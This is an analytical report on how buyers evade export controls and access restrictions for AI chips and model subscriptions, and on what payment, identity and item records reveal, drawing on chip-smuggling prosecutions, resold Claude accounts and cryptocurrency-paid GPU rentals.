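# Tracking purchases of AI chips and model access made outside traceable payment channels

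## What a purchase of chips or model access leaves behind

People who build or use artificial intelligence get computing power mainly by buying chips or by paying for access to a model that runs on someone else's chips. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Manufacturers commonly mount eight to a server, and large data centres run thousands of them. Buyers of model access may subscribe monthly to a chatbot such as Anthropic's Claude, or pay for a metered connection (an API) through which their own software sends requests.

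The United States restricts where the most powerful chips may go, and Anthropic refuses customers in some countries, including China. Some buyers get around these rules by paying in cash or cryptocurrency, or by having someone else pay, so the payment trail breaks off or leads to the wrong person. Governments have faced a similar problem with large cash purchases, chemicals used to make drugs and bombs, and rough diamonds, and researchers have studied how well some of the resulting rules worked.

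### Who wants to know

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency in the US Department of Commerce, has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022 for military reasons. *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (BIS, 2025) lists Chinese uses that range from battlefield planning to calculations for nuclear and hypersonic weapons. BIS wants to prevent diversion, the movement of lawfully sold goods to a buyer or country that the rules exclude. It later extended the controls to other destinations because Chinese organisations were seeking the chips through third countries and data centres abroad. BIS is therefore concerned above all with the end user, the person or organisation that uses the chip, who may be neither the payer nor the named buyer. This concern continues after the sale, since a change of end user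 within one country counts as a transfer, which can need its own licence.

Model companies monitor customers to enforce their own terms. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) barred organisations more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from an unsupported region, wherever those organisations operate. One of Anthropic's concerns was distillation, the training of a rival model on Claude's outputs. An updated policy that took effect on 12 November 2026 also covers access through cloud platforms and resellers, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России*. OpenAI set 20 November as the start date for screening outside services that give users direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

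Investigators begin after a fraud or a break-in and trace it back to a person. They can wait weeks for a bank or a court to answer. A seller who has to decide the same day whether to ship cannot wait that long, so a record that a prosecutor can subpoena may be no help to the seller.

### Three records and the rules that create them

A purchase can leave a payment record, an identity record and an item record. The payment record, kept by a bank, card network, payment app or public ledger, shows who sent money to whom. The identity record, kept by the seller, shows who the customer is and how the seller checked. The item record links a particular chip, server or account to its current holder, for example through a serial number or usage log.

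Different firms hold the records of a purchase. Banks hold most payment records, and the seller sees little beyond the sum and the name on the transfer, so it can't tell where the customer's money came from. In an export sale, the bank may also see some paperwork about the goods. Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN and the US Department of Commerce Issue Joint Alert*, a law firm's summary of official guidance, lists end-use certificates that accompany letters of credit, the SWIFT messages in which banks pass on payment instructions, and importers' wire transfers. But BIS accepts, according to the law firm MassPoint, that exporters generally know more than banks about whether an item falls under the controls. A bank that can trace the payment may still be unable to tell a restricted server from an ordinary one.

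Identity records stay with the seller or its contractor. Anthropic began asking some consumers for identification in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Under Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual presents a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone acting for an organisation also supplies its legal name, address and business registration number. Persona, the company Anthropic uses for these checks, stores the images, and Anthropic can open them on Persona's platform. Outsiders, including a bank with doubts about a cardholder, can get them only through valid legal process.

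A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a seller to establish, verify and record who the customer is before or during the sale. Banks work under demanding KYC rules, while chip exporters follow looser guidance with the same name. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, the "Know Your Customer" guidance attached to the US export regulations, an exporter that sees no warning signs, or "red flags", may rely on what the customer tells it and has no general duty to "go behind" those statements. One of BIS's examples of a red flag is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Once a red flag appears, the exporter must inquire, and it may not arrange its business to avoid finding out.

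When the customer is a company, the name on its papers may belong to a hired director or to another company. The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. American banks have duties to identify such owners, and Anthropic needs the same information to apply its majority-ownership test. If exporters knew that an organisation on a US restricted list owned part of a foreign party to a deal, BIS required them to find out how large the share was. In November 2025 the government suspended that duty until 9 November 2026.

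Banks also file suspicious-activity reports, which are confidential notices to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). A bank must file one when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction is part of a plan to break or evade any federal law. This includes the export controls, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN and BIS Issue Joint Notice*. In November 2023, FinCEN and BIS gave banks a key term to put in reports about export evasion. BIS's top enforcement official expected it to lead to more investigations and more additions to the restricted list, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New Joint Alert With FinCEN Will Result in More Export Enforcement Leads* (2023). The system depends on bank staff noticing something odd, and a well-documented transfer between two trading companies may not look suspicious.

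### How a payment record fails

Cash leaves no payment record unless the seller deposits it or a law requires the seller to report the sale. Under BIS's general guidance, it is a red flag when a customer offers cash for a very expensive item that buyers would normally finance. The eleven further red flags that BIS issued for AI chips in May 2025 cover the customer's trading history, its addresses and parent company, and whether the data centre has the power and cooling to run the machines, but none concerns the means of payment.

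An informal value transfer system makes money available in another place without sending it there through a bank. FinCEN (2025) described how this works in an advisory on Chinese networks that launder money for Mexican drug cartels. China lets its citizens convert only about $50,000 worth of yuan a year, so some of them want more dollars than they can lawfully get. The cartels hold dollar cash in the United States, and Mexico limits how much dollar cash its banks may accept. A broker takes the cartel's dollars while a partner in Mexico pays out the equivalent in pesos. The broker then sells the dollars to a Chinese customer, who pays by transferring yuan from one account in China to another. Investigators call these paired payments mirror transactions. The yuan transfer leaves an ordinary entry at a Chinese bank, and the dollars may leave another if somebody deposits them in America, but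 no bank holds a record linking the two.

The advisory is about drug money, so it is good evidence of how such a network hides a payment but weak evidence about AI chips. PYMNTS's *Chinese Money Laundering Networks Flagged as ‘Severe Threat’ by FinCEN* does report that the networks also buy electronics for resale or export. FinCEN counted 137,153 reports of suspected activity by these networks between 2020 and 2024, covering about 312 billion dollars, and deposit-taking institutions filed 85% of them, according to Payment Expert's *US watchdog warns on Chinese cartel cash in payments* (2025). The reports record only suspicions, but the total suggests that much "untraceable" money eventually passes through a bank.

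Card payments can also fail to identify the buyer. If a shop sells a prepaid card for cash and the issuer never asked for a name, the card network has a card number and a list of purchases but no name. If the card is stolen, the payment record wrongly identifies the victim as the buyer until the victim disputes the charge.

Most cryptocurrency transfers are recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger that anyone can read. The ledger identifies the parties only by addresses, which are strings of letters and numbers that anyone can generate for free. The biggest exception to this anonymity, according to a 2025 investigation by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, is exchanges, the companies that hold tokens for customers much as a bank holds deposits. Investigators can often recognise an exchange's addresses and ask it who the customer was, but the answer is only as reliable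 as the exchange's identity checks. In 2020 the investigator Richard Sanders reportedly opened accounts on major platforms with fake IDs while dressed as Borat and as Taylor Swift. KuCoin, one exchange he singled out, disputed his claims at the time, and in 2025 it admitted in a guilty plea that it had failed to check customers properly. Monero, the best known of a few currencies called privacy coins, conceals the sender, recipient and amount on the ledger itself.

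Crypto-to-cash desks can swap tokens for banknotes over a counter without checking the customer's identity, and many will also take banknotes for tokens. The usual token is tether, a stablecoin, or fixed-value cryptocurrency token, worth one US dollar. At a desk in a Kyiv casino, ICIJ's reporter signed a form giving an anonymous username on a messaging app, sent 1,200 tether, and left with twelve hundred-dollar bills. He visited more than a dozen such shops in Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates, saw over 130,000 dollars change hands, and rarely heard anyone ask for identification. He had a guide who knew where to look, so his visits can't show what share of desks operate this way. The analytics firm Crystal found that desks in Hong Kong alone handled at least 2.5 billion dollars in crypto in 2024.

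Investigators can trace funds across the public ledger as far as the desk, but no further. Alona Katz, who leads the cryptocurrency unit at the Brooklyn District Attorney's Office, told ICIJ that her team repeatedly traces stolen savings to what look like desks in Ukraine but cannot find out which business runs them or where. Sanders has tried to identify desks by making small trades with them and labelling their addresses, more than 11,200 so far. Some desks in Dubai replace their addresses every couple of weeks, so his labels go out of date almost as fast as he can make them.

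The last failure requires no special technology: someone else pays for the buyer. The payment record is then complete and accurate, but the name in it is not the real buyer's. A third party's name on a transfer proves little by itself, since parent companies routinely pay for subsidiaries and employers for staff. FCIB (2024), an association for trade-credit professionals, lists payment through a third country as a related warning sign. The goods go to country A while the money goes to country B, usually to a shell company, which has no real business of its own.

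### Traceable by whom?

Whether a payment is traceable depends on who is trying to trace it. Suppose a programmer in Shanghai buys access to Claude from a Chinese reseller and pays through WeChat or Alipay, the two dominant Chinese payment apps. The app's operator has a record tied to a real name, and the Chinese authorities can read it. Anthropic sees the card the reseller used but not the programmer's payment, and an American prosecutor would have to ask Beijing for help to get the record. American investigators face the same obstacle with the yuan half of a mirror transaction.

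An anonymous payer and a hidden end user are also different problems, and either can occur without the other. If a student in Toronto pays for a subscription anonymously with a prepaid card but verifies the account with her own passport, Anthropic loses almost nothing, because the passport identifies her. A front company buys in its own name to hide the end user. It can pay for servers by bank transfer, with invoices and a tax number, and every bank involved will find a real company with a real account. Stricter payment rules would not catch either of them, though the student does not need to be caught. To find a hidden end user, a monitor needs a good identity record or a good item record.

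### A server bought through a reseller

A manufacturer might sell a server with eight restricted GPUs to a reseller in a third country, and the reseller then sell it to a company that says it will install the server in a local data centre.

A chip sale through a reseller involves two payments. The reseller wires the first to the manufacturer, whose bank has a record of it. The final buyer pays the reseller separately, through other banks or in cash, without involving the manufacturer or its bank, so even a perfect record of the first payment would identify only the reseller, not the final buyer.

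BIS recommends a signed certification for the identity record, covering every party's role, the headquarters of the customer and its ultimate parent, the installation address, and whether the customer plans to use the goods, stock them or resell them, and to whom. BIS also treats a distributor's order for advanced computing equipment as a red flag when the ultimate user is uncertain. An honest exporter should therefore not proceed if part of the form is blank. A plausible false name is harder to catch, because the customer supplies nearly all of the information and the exporter may believe it unless something looks wrong.

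The item record starts with serial numbers and a delivery address. BIS advises sellers to get a written statement from the data centre that the end user has permission to operate there and that the site can run such servers. It also calls visits by the seller or an independent auditor good practice. These steps establish where the server is on the day of the check. If someone moves the server a month later, its serial number stays the same and the seller's file still lists the old address. BIS asks for additional scrutiny of data centres of 10 megawatts or more, but a single server draws far less power than that.

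### A subscription used by someone else

A model subscription at 200 dollars a month is a far smaller purchase, and the seller keeps learning about it after the sale. Anthropic offers Claude in Indonesia but not in China. For *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, an investigation for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Cheng interviewed people who open accounts in Indonesia for customers in China.

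Anthropic collects payment details at sign-up and uses Stripe for billing, according to the *Provision record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policies. In the cases Cheng describes, the brokers supplied the card, so the payment record includes no payment from the Indonesian or the user. The user pays a reseller, whose prices are in yuan or a dollar stablecoin, and Anthropic has no record of that payment.

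The identity record can show a genuine ID and a matching selfie from a real person in a permitted country, but not who actually uses the account, which is what Anthropic wants to know. Finding the account holder would not help much either. One holder, a 24-year-old woman who earned about a dollar for opening an account, dealt with the brokers only by text and never learned who would use it.

The remaining record is the item record, which the model company is much better placed to keep than the chip maker. Under its *Privacy Policy*, Anthropic collects what users type and what Claude answers, and the version in force since July 2026 also covers device and connection information, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*. The actual user generates this record with every request. Access from an unsupported region can lead to an identity check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic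 Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). One seller of ready-made verifications warned its customers that a Claude account might be banned immediately after passing the check, with no refund, so a valid ID evidently does not guarantee continued access.

A usage log may not contain the user's name, and it is harder to interpret when requests come through a proxy service, a reseller that forwards many customers' requests through accounts in other names. Anthropic may conclude from the log that the account holder and the user are probably different people, which is enough to close the account. But an investigator trying to identify the user still has only the name of an account holder in Indonesia.

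## Smuggled Nvidia chips and how they were paid for

Nvidia's GPUs dominate AI data centres, and exporting its most powerful ones to China requires an American licence. On 3 December 2026 the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. American officials have alleged that billions of dollars of Nvidia hardware reached China over the past few years, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*.

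In a Taiwanese case from August 2026, prosecutors calculated that two resellers made 21.2 million dollars on 74 servers after paying for the hardware, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人*. That is about 287,000 dollars a server, enough to pay several intermediaries and still make a profit if customs officers stop a shipment.

Court papers are the best public evidence of how buyers paid, because prosecutors can obtain bank records. But the papers cover only the people investigators caught, and most of the claims below are allegations.

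### Wire transfers from China

Prosecutors say Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li used their company in Tampa, Florida, Janford Realtor, as a front to buy Nvidia chips for customers in China. The company never took part in a real-estate transaction. Prosecutors also charged Jing Chen, a Chinese student living in Tampa, and Brian Raymond, whose electronics company in Alabama allegedly supplied the chips. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), the group exported 400 A100s, an older data-centre chip, between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further exports, one of ten supercomputers containing the newer H100 and one of 50 H200s, which are newer still.

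The four allegedly received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. The money went to the account of Raymond's company or came through Janford Realtor, according to World Journal's *走私Nvidia晶片 繞道泰國、馬來西亞再轉運中國 2中國人1華裔被訴*. Ho and Raymond allegedly forged documents to disguise the chip models and the final recipient. Janford Realtor's name may also have made the transfers look less suspicious to the bank, since a Florida property company can have legitimate reasons to receive large sums from abroad.

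Fortune (2025) reported that Ho, Chen and Li allegedly found the Chinese customers before ordering the chips through Janford and a second American company, which the indictment does not name. When it announced the arrests, the Justice Department did not say what had first led investigators to the group.

Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, handled far more hardware. Both pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. The shipping papers misdescribed the goods and their recipients.

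The Wire China traced one of the payments through the court documents. On 15 January 2025, Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later, Hsu paid the same amount to the computer maker Lenovo as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards, the circuit boards that hold the GPUs. The boards came with 2,400 GPUs, at about $23,000 a chip. A supplier of Fortune Global stated in regulatory filings that Fortune Global belonged to another firm, Shengda. Shengda did not respond to The Wire China's questions, and both firms' English-language websites went offline after the reporters got in touch.

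Lenovo would have received its deposit from an American company. Hao Global's bank could see the same sum arrive and leave within two days, but many ordinary traders pay suppliers with a customer's deposit. The payments look suspicious only to someone who can compare the bank's records with the seller's order and the export papers, and neither the bank nor the seller had all three.

Hsu's case was part of a wider investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, in which prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company. Gong's associates allegedly obtained GPUs through straw purchasers, people who buy in their own names for someone else. Workers at several American warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand, and the export papers described the GPUs as generic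 computer parts. The records would therefore have been false about the goods as well as the buyer, and a customs officer who opened a box would have found a label that matched the paperwork. Prosecutors accuse Yuan of recruiting inspectors for the relabelled goods and agreeing to tell them not to mention China.

ALX Solutions' payment records contradicted its shipping papers. ALX made more than 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's description of the complaint. None of the firms named as recipients paid ALX. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including a $1 million payment in January 2024. This is close to FCIB's warning sign about third-country payments. Checking whether the named recipient paid is about the simplest check available, since a genuine importer normally pays for what it imports.

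### When the money comes from a permitted country

Federal agents arrested Greg Lui, whose company is Earthmade Computer, near Los Angeles on 1 October 2026 on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. The U.S. Department of Justice announced the arrest the same day in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

The indictment covers purchases and shipments in 2023 and 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Greg Lui DOJ charges*. Lui allegedly gave American manufacturers documents that named end users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where this hardware needed no licence.

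Earthmade's money came from Malaysia too. Between January and October 2024 it received more than 176 million dollars from two shipment companies based there, according to L.A. Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). The paperwork, the first leg of the journey and the payment were therefore all tied to the same permitted region. A careful bank might still have questioned the payments, because shipping companies normally charge for moving goods and seldom buy them. Such large payments to a computer dealer suggest that the two companies were paying for someone else. Outsiders can't tell whether Earthmade's bank noticed, because banks' reports of suspicious activity are confidential.

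Prosecutors rely on an email to connect one of the orders to China. In January 2024 Lui ordered 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million, and a packing list shows they were shipped from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, one of Lui's alleged partners emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone on to China. The bank records alone would have shown only a payment from Malaysia for servers delivered there.

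The largest American case involves Super Micro Computer, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The buyer on paper was a Southeast Asian company that prosecutors call Company-1. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed Company-1's executives to order servers as if for their own use, and false documents presented Company-1 as the end user. Company-1 bought about 2.5 billion dollars' worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Servers worth at least 510 million dollars allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Super Micro is not a defendant, according to its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement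 on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

The Justice Department did not say in its announcement how anyone paid. Company-1 probably paid Super Micro through banks, since a publicly traded manufacturer is unlikely to have accepted $2.5 billion in cash. Super Micro would not have seen how the Chinese customers paid Company-1 or its brokers.

Super Micro's auditors checked on the servers in August 2025, after the sale. Prosecutors say that by then the real machines were in China and the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. They allegedly reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker moving labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas. An inspector who only compares serial numbers with an invoice can therefore mistake a replica for a real server.

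The charges against three people named Zheng, Kelly and English also involve a false buyer in a third country. In October 2023, English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a California hardware company while claiming to act for a firm in Thailand, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Six hundred of the servers contained a controlled chip, and prosecutors say the three intended them for China.

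### The Keelung case

Prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, say Super Micro's Taiwanese subsidiary reviewed where a buyer's money came from when it ordered servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, according to UDN's *高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人 美超微未涉案協理「因拿封口費」成被告*. Customers in Taiwan also needed Nvidia's approval, had to sign statements about the end user and end use, and could not resell the servers. Anyone ordering eight or more had to accept a site visit.

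The nominal buyer was Feihu Technology, a Taiwanese server dealer that Nvidia had approved. Prosecutors say that a Super Micro sales manager told Feihu in advance how the review worked. One of Super Micro's distributors then made the purchase and advanced the money, so Feihu avoided the review of its funds. An Nvidia manager surnamed Chang allegedly concealed that Feihu did not have enough money and that a company in mainland China paid for the goods, both of which the review should have revealed.

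Feihu declared in September 2025 that it was the end user and would install the servers in Taiwan. Two days later, staff from Nvidia and Super Micro inspected the data centre where it claimed to rent space. Feihu presented a price quotation as if it were a lease, and the space could not have supported 130 servers. Chang allegedly knew this and let his colleagues believe that everything complied, and Super Micro approved all 130 servers.

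Feihu's original customer then failed to pay. According to UDN's *輝達、美超微爆內鬼！高階AI伺服器非法輸陸 8人起訴*, Feihu feared that Nvidia would remove it from the approved list if it did not complete the purchase, so it accepted Chinese buyers the distributor helped it find. Sixteen servers went directly to China, 50 through Indonesia, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong.

The scheme was discovered through a drug-smuggling investigation, not through its payments. Taiwan's coast guard was conducting that investigation when it came across a man declaring AI servers for export with false papers, according to UDN's *營造假機房…高階AI伺服器非法轉賣 內神通外鬼撈6億*. Customs officers also demanded an export permit for the last 56 servers, which he had declared as bound for Japan. He supported his application with fabricated material, but those servers never left Taiwan.

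Prosecutors charged eight people with breach of trust and forgery, and a ninth separately over money taken from the distributor. UDN's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿* reports that an employee of the data centre denied the accusations at a November hearing. He compared his firm to a landlord and argued that customers in the industry often move their servers. UDN's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案輝達喊冤 基檢：輝達台灣張姓經理是放行核心人物* reports that Nvidia told Bloomberg its own investigation had found no sign that its employee knew of the alleged diversion, but that prosecutors maintain he was the central figure in releasing the chips.

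### What makes up the 974 million dollars

Press reports put the combined figure for the Janford, Hao Global, Super Micro and Earthmade cases at about 974 million dollars. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as the value of the chips and servers traced to China in these cases. The figures that prosecutors published add up to 973.89 million dollars, but they measure different things.

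| Case | Millions of dollars in the total | What the figure measures | Incoming payments that prosecutors mention | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford | 3.89 | Money received from China | 3.89 million | Allegation |
| Hao Global | 160 | Chips exported, including attempts | Over 50 million, from China | Guilty pleas |
| Super Micro | 510 | Servers diverted in a few weeks of 2025 | None | Allegation |
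| Earthmade | 300 | Servers smuggled | Over 176 million, from Malaysia | Allegation |

Only the Hao Global figure, about a sixth of the total, is backed by guilty pleas, and it includes chips that Hsu tried, perhaps unsuccessfully, to export. The remaining $814 million is alleged. Hart (2026), in *Chip-Smuggling Indictment Highlights Nvidia's Supply Chain and Export Challenges*, refers to a Super Micro contractor's conviction, but Faisal, writing seven weeks later, mentions only two guilty pleas across the four cases, so Hart's claim needs confirmation from the court.

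The total may also be too low. Prosecutors valued only a few weeks of Super Micro diversions and gave no figure for the rest of the 2.5 billion dollars in purchases. The total also leaves out ALX, the Thai order and everything in Taiwan. Because it covers only what prosecutors chose to quantify, it can't serve as an estimate of the trade.

The incoming transfers, which are more useful for understanding payment, total about $230 million, nearly all of it from Hao Global and Earthmade. Prosecutors have therefore said where the money came from for only part of the hardware, and for none of the Super Micro servers.

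### Why cash may be missing from the court files

The identity records were misleading in all of these cases because somebody named a buyer or end user who was not going to keep the chips. The payment records were more reliable. In the Janford, Hao Global and ALX cases they led back to China or Hong Kong, and in the Keelung case they would have done so if the people who knew had passed the information on. These cases suggest that a rule against anonymous payment would have stopped very little, because the payers mostly used companies and bank accounts.

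Stricter identity checks would not necessarily have worked either, because the person reviewing a customer's answers may have helped to write them. Prosecutors accuse the supplier in the Janford case, a founder of Super Micro, and employees of Nvidia and Super Micro in Taiwan. Faisal argues that the smugglers bought the chips legally and hid the destination from suppliers further up the chain. That fits Hao Global and Earthmade, but in the other cases some people on the selling side allegedly knew where the chips were going.

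A more basic reason for caution is that bank transfers make a case easier to bring. Prosecutors charged Ho with nine counts of money laundering and Raymond with seven, in addition to the export charges, and they charged Lui with conspiracy to launder money. Someone who buys a few GPUs with cash in Shenzhen leaves American investigators with no transfer records to subpoena and probably no defendant within reach. The American court files could therefore look the same as they do now even if half of all smuggled chips were bought this way.

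The department's announcements on Janford, Operation Gatekeeper and Super Micro don't mention anyone paying for chips with cryptocurrency or cash. The closest they come is the seizure in Operation Gatekeeper of more than 50 million dollars in "Nvidia technologies and cash". The department did not break the figure down or explain where the cash came from, so the cash could have been the proceeds of cash sales or money from a bank account.

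The Keelung case is a small check on this bias, because investigators found it through the goods. If smugglers commonly paid cash for large orders, a case discovered at customs would be a likely place to see it. Prosecutors instead describe a distributor's advance and money from a mainland company. This is only one case, but it fits the practical limits on large purchases, since Lenovo and Super Micro sell to businesses and a buyer who wants 300 baseboards from an established manufacturer will almost certainly have to pay through a bank.

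Cash and cryptocurrency could matter more in small purchases, where a buyer needs a handful of chips and deals with a stallholder or another user, and in payments inside China from the company that ultimately uses the servers to the broker who finds them. China's limit on currency conversion gives private buyers a reason to use the informal networks that FinCEN has described, but prosecutors have not alleged this in the Janford, Gatekeeper or Super Micro announcements. American court files usually trace the money only from the point where it reaches a company outside China, and by then it may already have passed through several intermediaries.

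This also limits what banks can do with the key term FinCEN and BIS gave them for reporting export evasion. A bank has a fair chance of spotting ALX, whose supposed customers never paid, or a property company that spends its foreign income on supercomputers. Company-1 would have been much harder to spot because it placed its orders with a well-known American supplier.

### Nvidia and the Thai buyer

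Prosecutors have not publicly named Company-1. On 8 May 2026 Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, identified it as OBON Corp, a Bangkok company connected with Thailand's national AI programme, and reported that the Chinese technology group Alibaba was among the final customers. Alibaba denied any business relationship with Super Micro, OBON or the brokers in the indictment and said it had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Reuters could not reach OBON, according to MGR Online's *งานเข้า! สหรัฐฯ สงสัยว่าชิป Nvidia ถูกลักลอบส่งขาย 'จีน' ผ่านบริษัทใน 'ไทย'*.

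Nvidia replied by email that it expected its partners to comply strictly with the rules at every level and would keep working with the government on enforcement. This puts the responsibility on companies such as Super Micro, which sold the servers. Huang similarly suggested in the Senate that diversion probably happened among "our customer's customer's customer". But American officials have reportedly also pointed to gaps in Nvidia's own checks, according to Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*.

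Nvidia's argument that it is far removed from the end buyers is reasonable. It sells mainly to server makers, and in the Super Micro case the people who allegedly deceived the compliance staff worked for the server maker. But in the Keelung case Nvidia approved the buyer, allocated the chips and sent its own staff to the data centre, which weakens the argument by showing that it can look well beyond its direct customer when it chooses to. The main dispute is whether it looked as closely at OBON, and the public evidence does not settle this.

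According to prosecutors, Super Micro's auditors went to a warehouse that Company-1 had rented and found what appeared to be its servers in storage. This was a possible warning sign, because a company that buys AI servers for its own use loses money every month they sit unplugged. There could be an innocent explanation, such as a delayed data centre, but a seller could have asked when the servers would be switched on and then checked. BIS had advised sellers that May to find out whether a customer's data centre had the power and cooling to run the servers.

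Huang's public statements have changed considerably. On 17 May 2025 he said that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. Prosecutors say that at least half a billion dollars' worth of Super Micro servers had left for China in the preceding weeks, though that does not show that he knew. Huang also said that Nvidia had repeatedly tested and sampled data centres around the world and found no diversion. But the replicas in the Super Micro case were meant to pass this kind of inspection, so a clean result was weaker evidence than he suggested.

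In a closed House interview that lasted nearly 12 hours, Huang declined to repeat his earlier denials and said that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused him of "willful blindness". But Dan Traficonte, who studies the technology rivalry between the United States and China at Northeastern University, told CBS News that a determined customer could have deceived Nvidia even if the company had done everything in its power to prevent it.

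Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a data-centre operator in Singapore that American officials suspect of diverting hardware. Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a list of barred customers in June 2025, but Huang testified that he learned of this only later and maintained that Megaspeed had not diverted any hardware. Megaspeed and Nvidia both deny wrongdoing.

Huang promised the Senate a new chief compliance officer, a board committee on export controls and software to track Nvidia's chips after sale. Nvidia had already told Dell, Super Micro and other hardware partners in November 2026 to suspend deliveries of servers with its advanced chips to Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries, according to Thailand Business News' *Nvidia Freezes AI Server Deliveries to Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries* (2026). The suspension is a blunter measure because it also delays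 deliveries to honest buyers, however good their paperwork is.

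## Renting GPUs with cryptocurrency

A GPU rented over the internet stays in its owner's building, so nobody has to forge export papers or move serial-number stickers, and the item record correctly shows where the chip is. It is harder to establish who is using it. Hosts usually learn something about the user from a card payment, but from a cryptocurrency payment they may learn only an address on a public ledger.

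### Account balances and escrow

The simpler arrangement is a prepaid account. Customers of Hyperbolic, a GPU rental company, connect a cryptocurrency wallet (the software that controls an address) to their account and send stablecoins to a company address. They receive credits to spend on GPU time. Apart from the deposit, this is an ordinary cloud service. The transfer to Hyperbolic appears on the public ledger, but the record of which machines the customer used, and for how long, is in the company's private books. If a machine belongs to somebody else, a host of this kind pays the owner separately.

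Akash Network is a marketplace where independent hardware owners compete for each job. According to Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*, the customer posts a description of the hardware they need and the highest price they will pay, and puts a deposit into escrow. Software on the blockchain, often called a smart contract, releases the deposit under fixed rules. Owners then have about five minutes to bid. When the customer accepts a bid, the blockchain records a lease, and the customer sends the owner detailed instructions for the job.

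While the job runs, the escrow account pays the owner about every six seconds. Akash Network's *GPU Rental Pricing* gives the average price of an H100 as $2.73 an hour on 25 November 2026, and at that price each payment is a little under half a cent. The job stops if the deposit runs out, and the customer gets back whatever is left when the lease closes. Two strangers can do business without learning each other's names because the owner risks at most a few seconds of unpaid work and the customer at most the deposit.

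The deposit is in ACT, a credit worth about a dollar. Customers buy it with a card or with AKT, Akash's own cryptocurrency, and owners exchange the ACT they earn for AKT. Akash introduced this system in March 2026, according to TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*, which summarises a report by the research firm Messari. Before that, customers paid in a stablecoin.

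### What the ledger and the host can see

The blockchain of Akash, a decentralised marketplace, records the order, the bids, the lease, the price and the addresses on both sides. Anyone can look up how much capacity an address has rented, from which owner and for how long. Outsiders can learn far less about a customer of Hyperbolic, a conventional company, because the ledger shows only a deposit.

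The blockchain doesn't store a job's detailed instructions. When a customer changes a job, the blockchain records only a hash, a short fingerprint that can confirm a document someone already has but can't be turned back into the text. The machine's owner receives the full instructions, starts the programs, and can see the internet addresses that connect to the machine, though these may not lead to the customer.

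The ledger and the owner's files may not name the person who controls the wallet or show whether that person is the end user. Tracing the money back to an exchange may supply a name, but a shared funding source can mislead investigators. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, point out that companies that manage wallets for many customers normally fund them all from one treasury. On the ledger, this looks the same as one person running hundreds of wallets.

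An investigator looking into a Hyperbolic customer has one company to approach, but Akash had an average of 58 active hardware owners in the first quarter of 2026, according to TokenPost. Since early that year, Akash has also let people rent out graphics cards they keep at home. The Akash Network *Terms of Service* for this programme cover the RTX 4090 and 5090, which are high-end gaming cards. A proposed American rule would make cloud companies verify their foreign customers, which would be a heavy burden for someone renting out a single gaming card from home.

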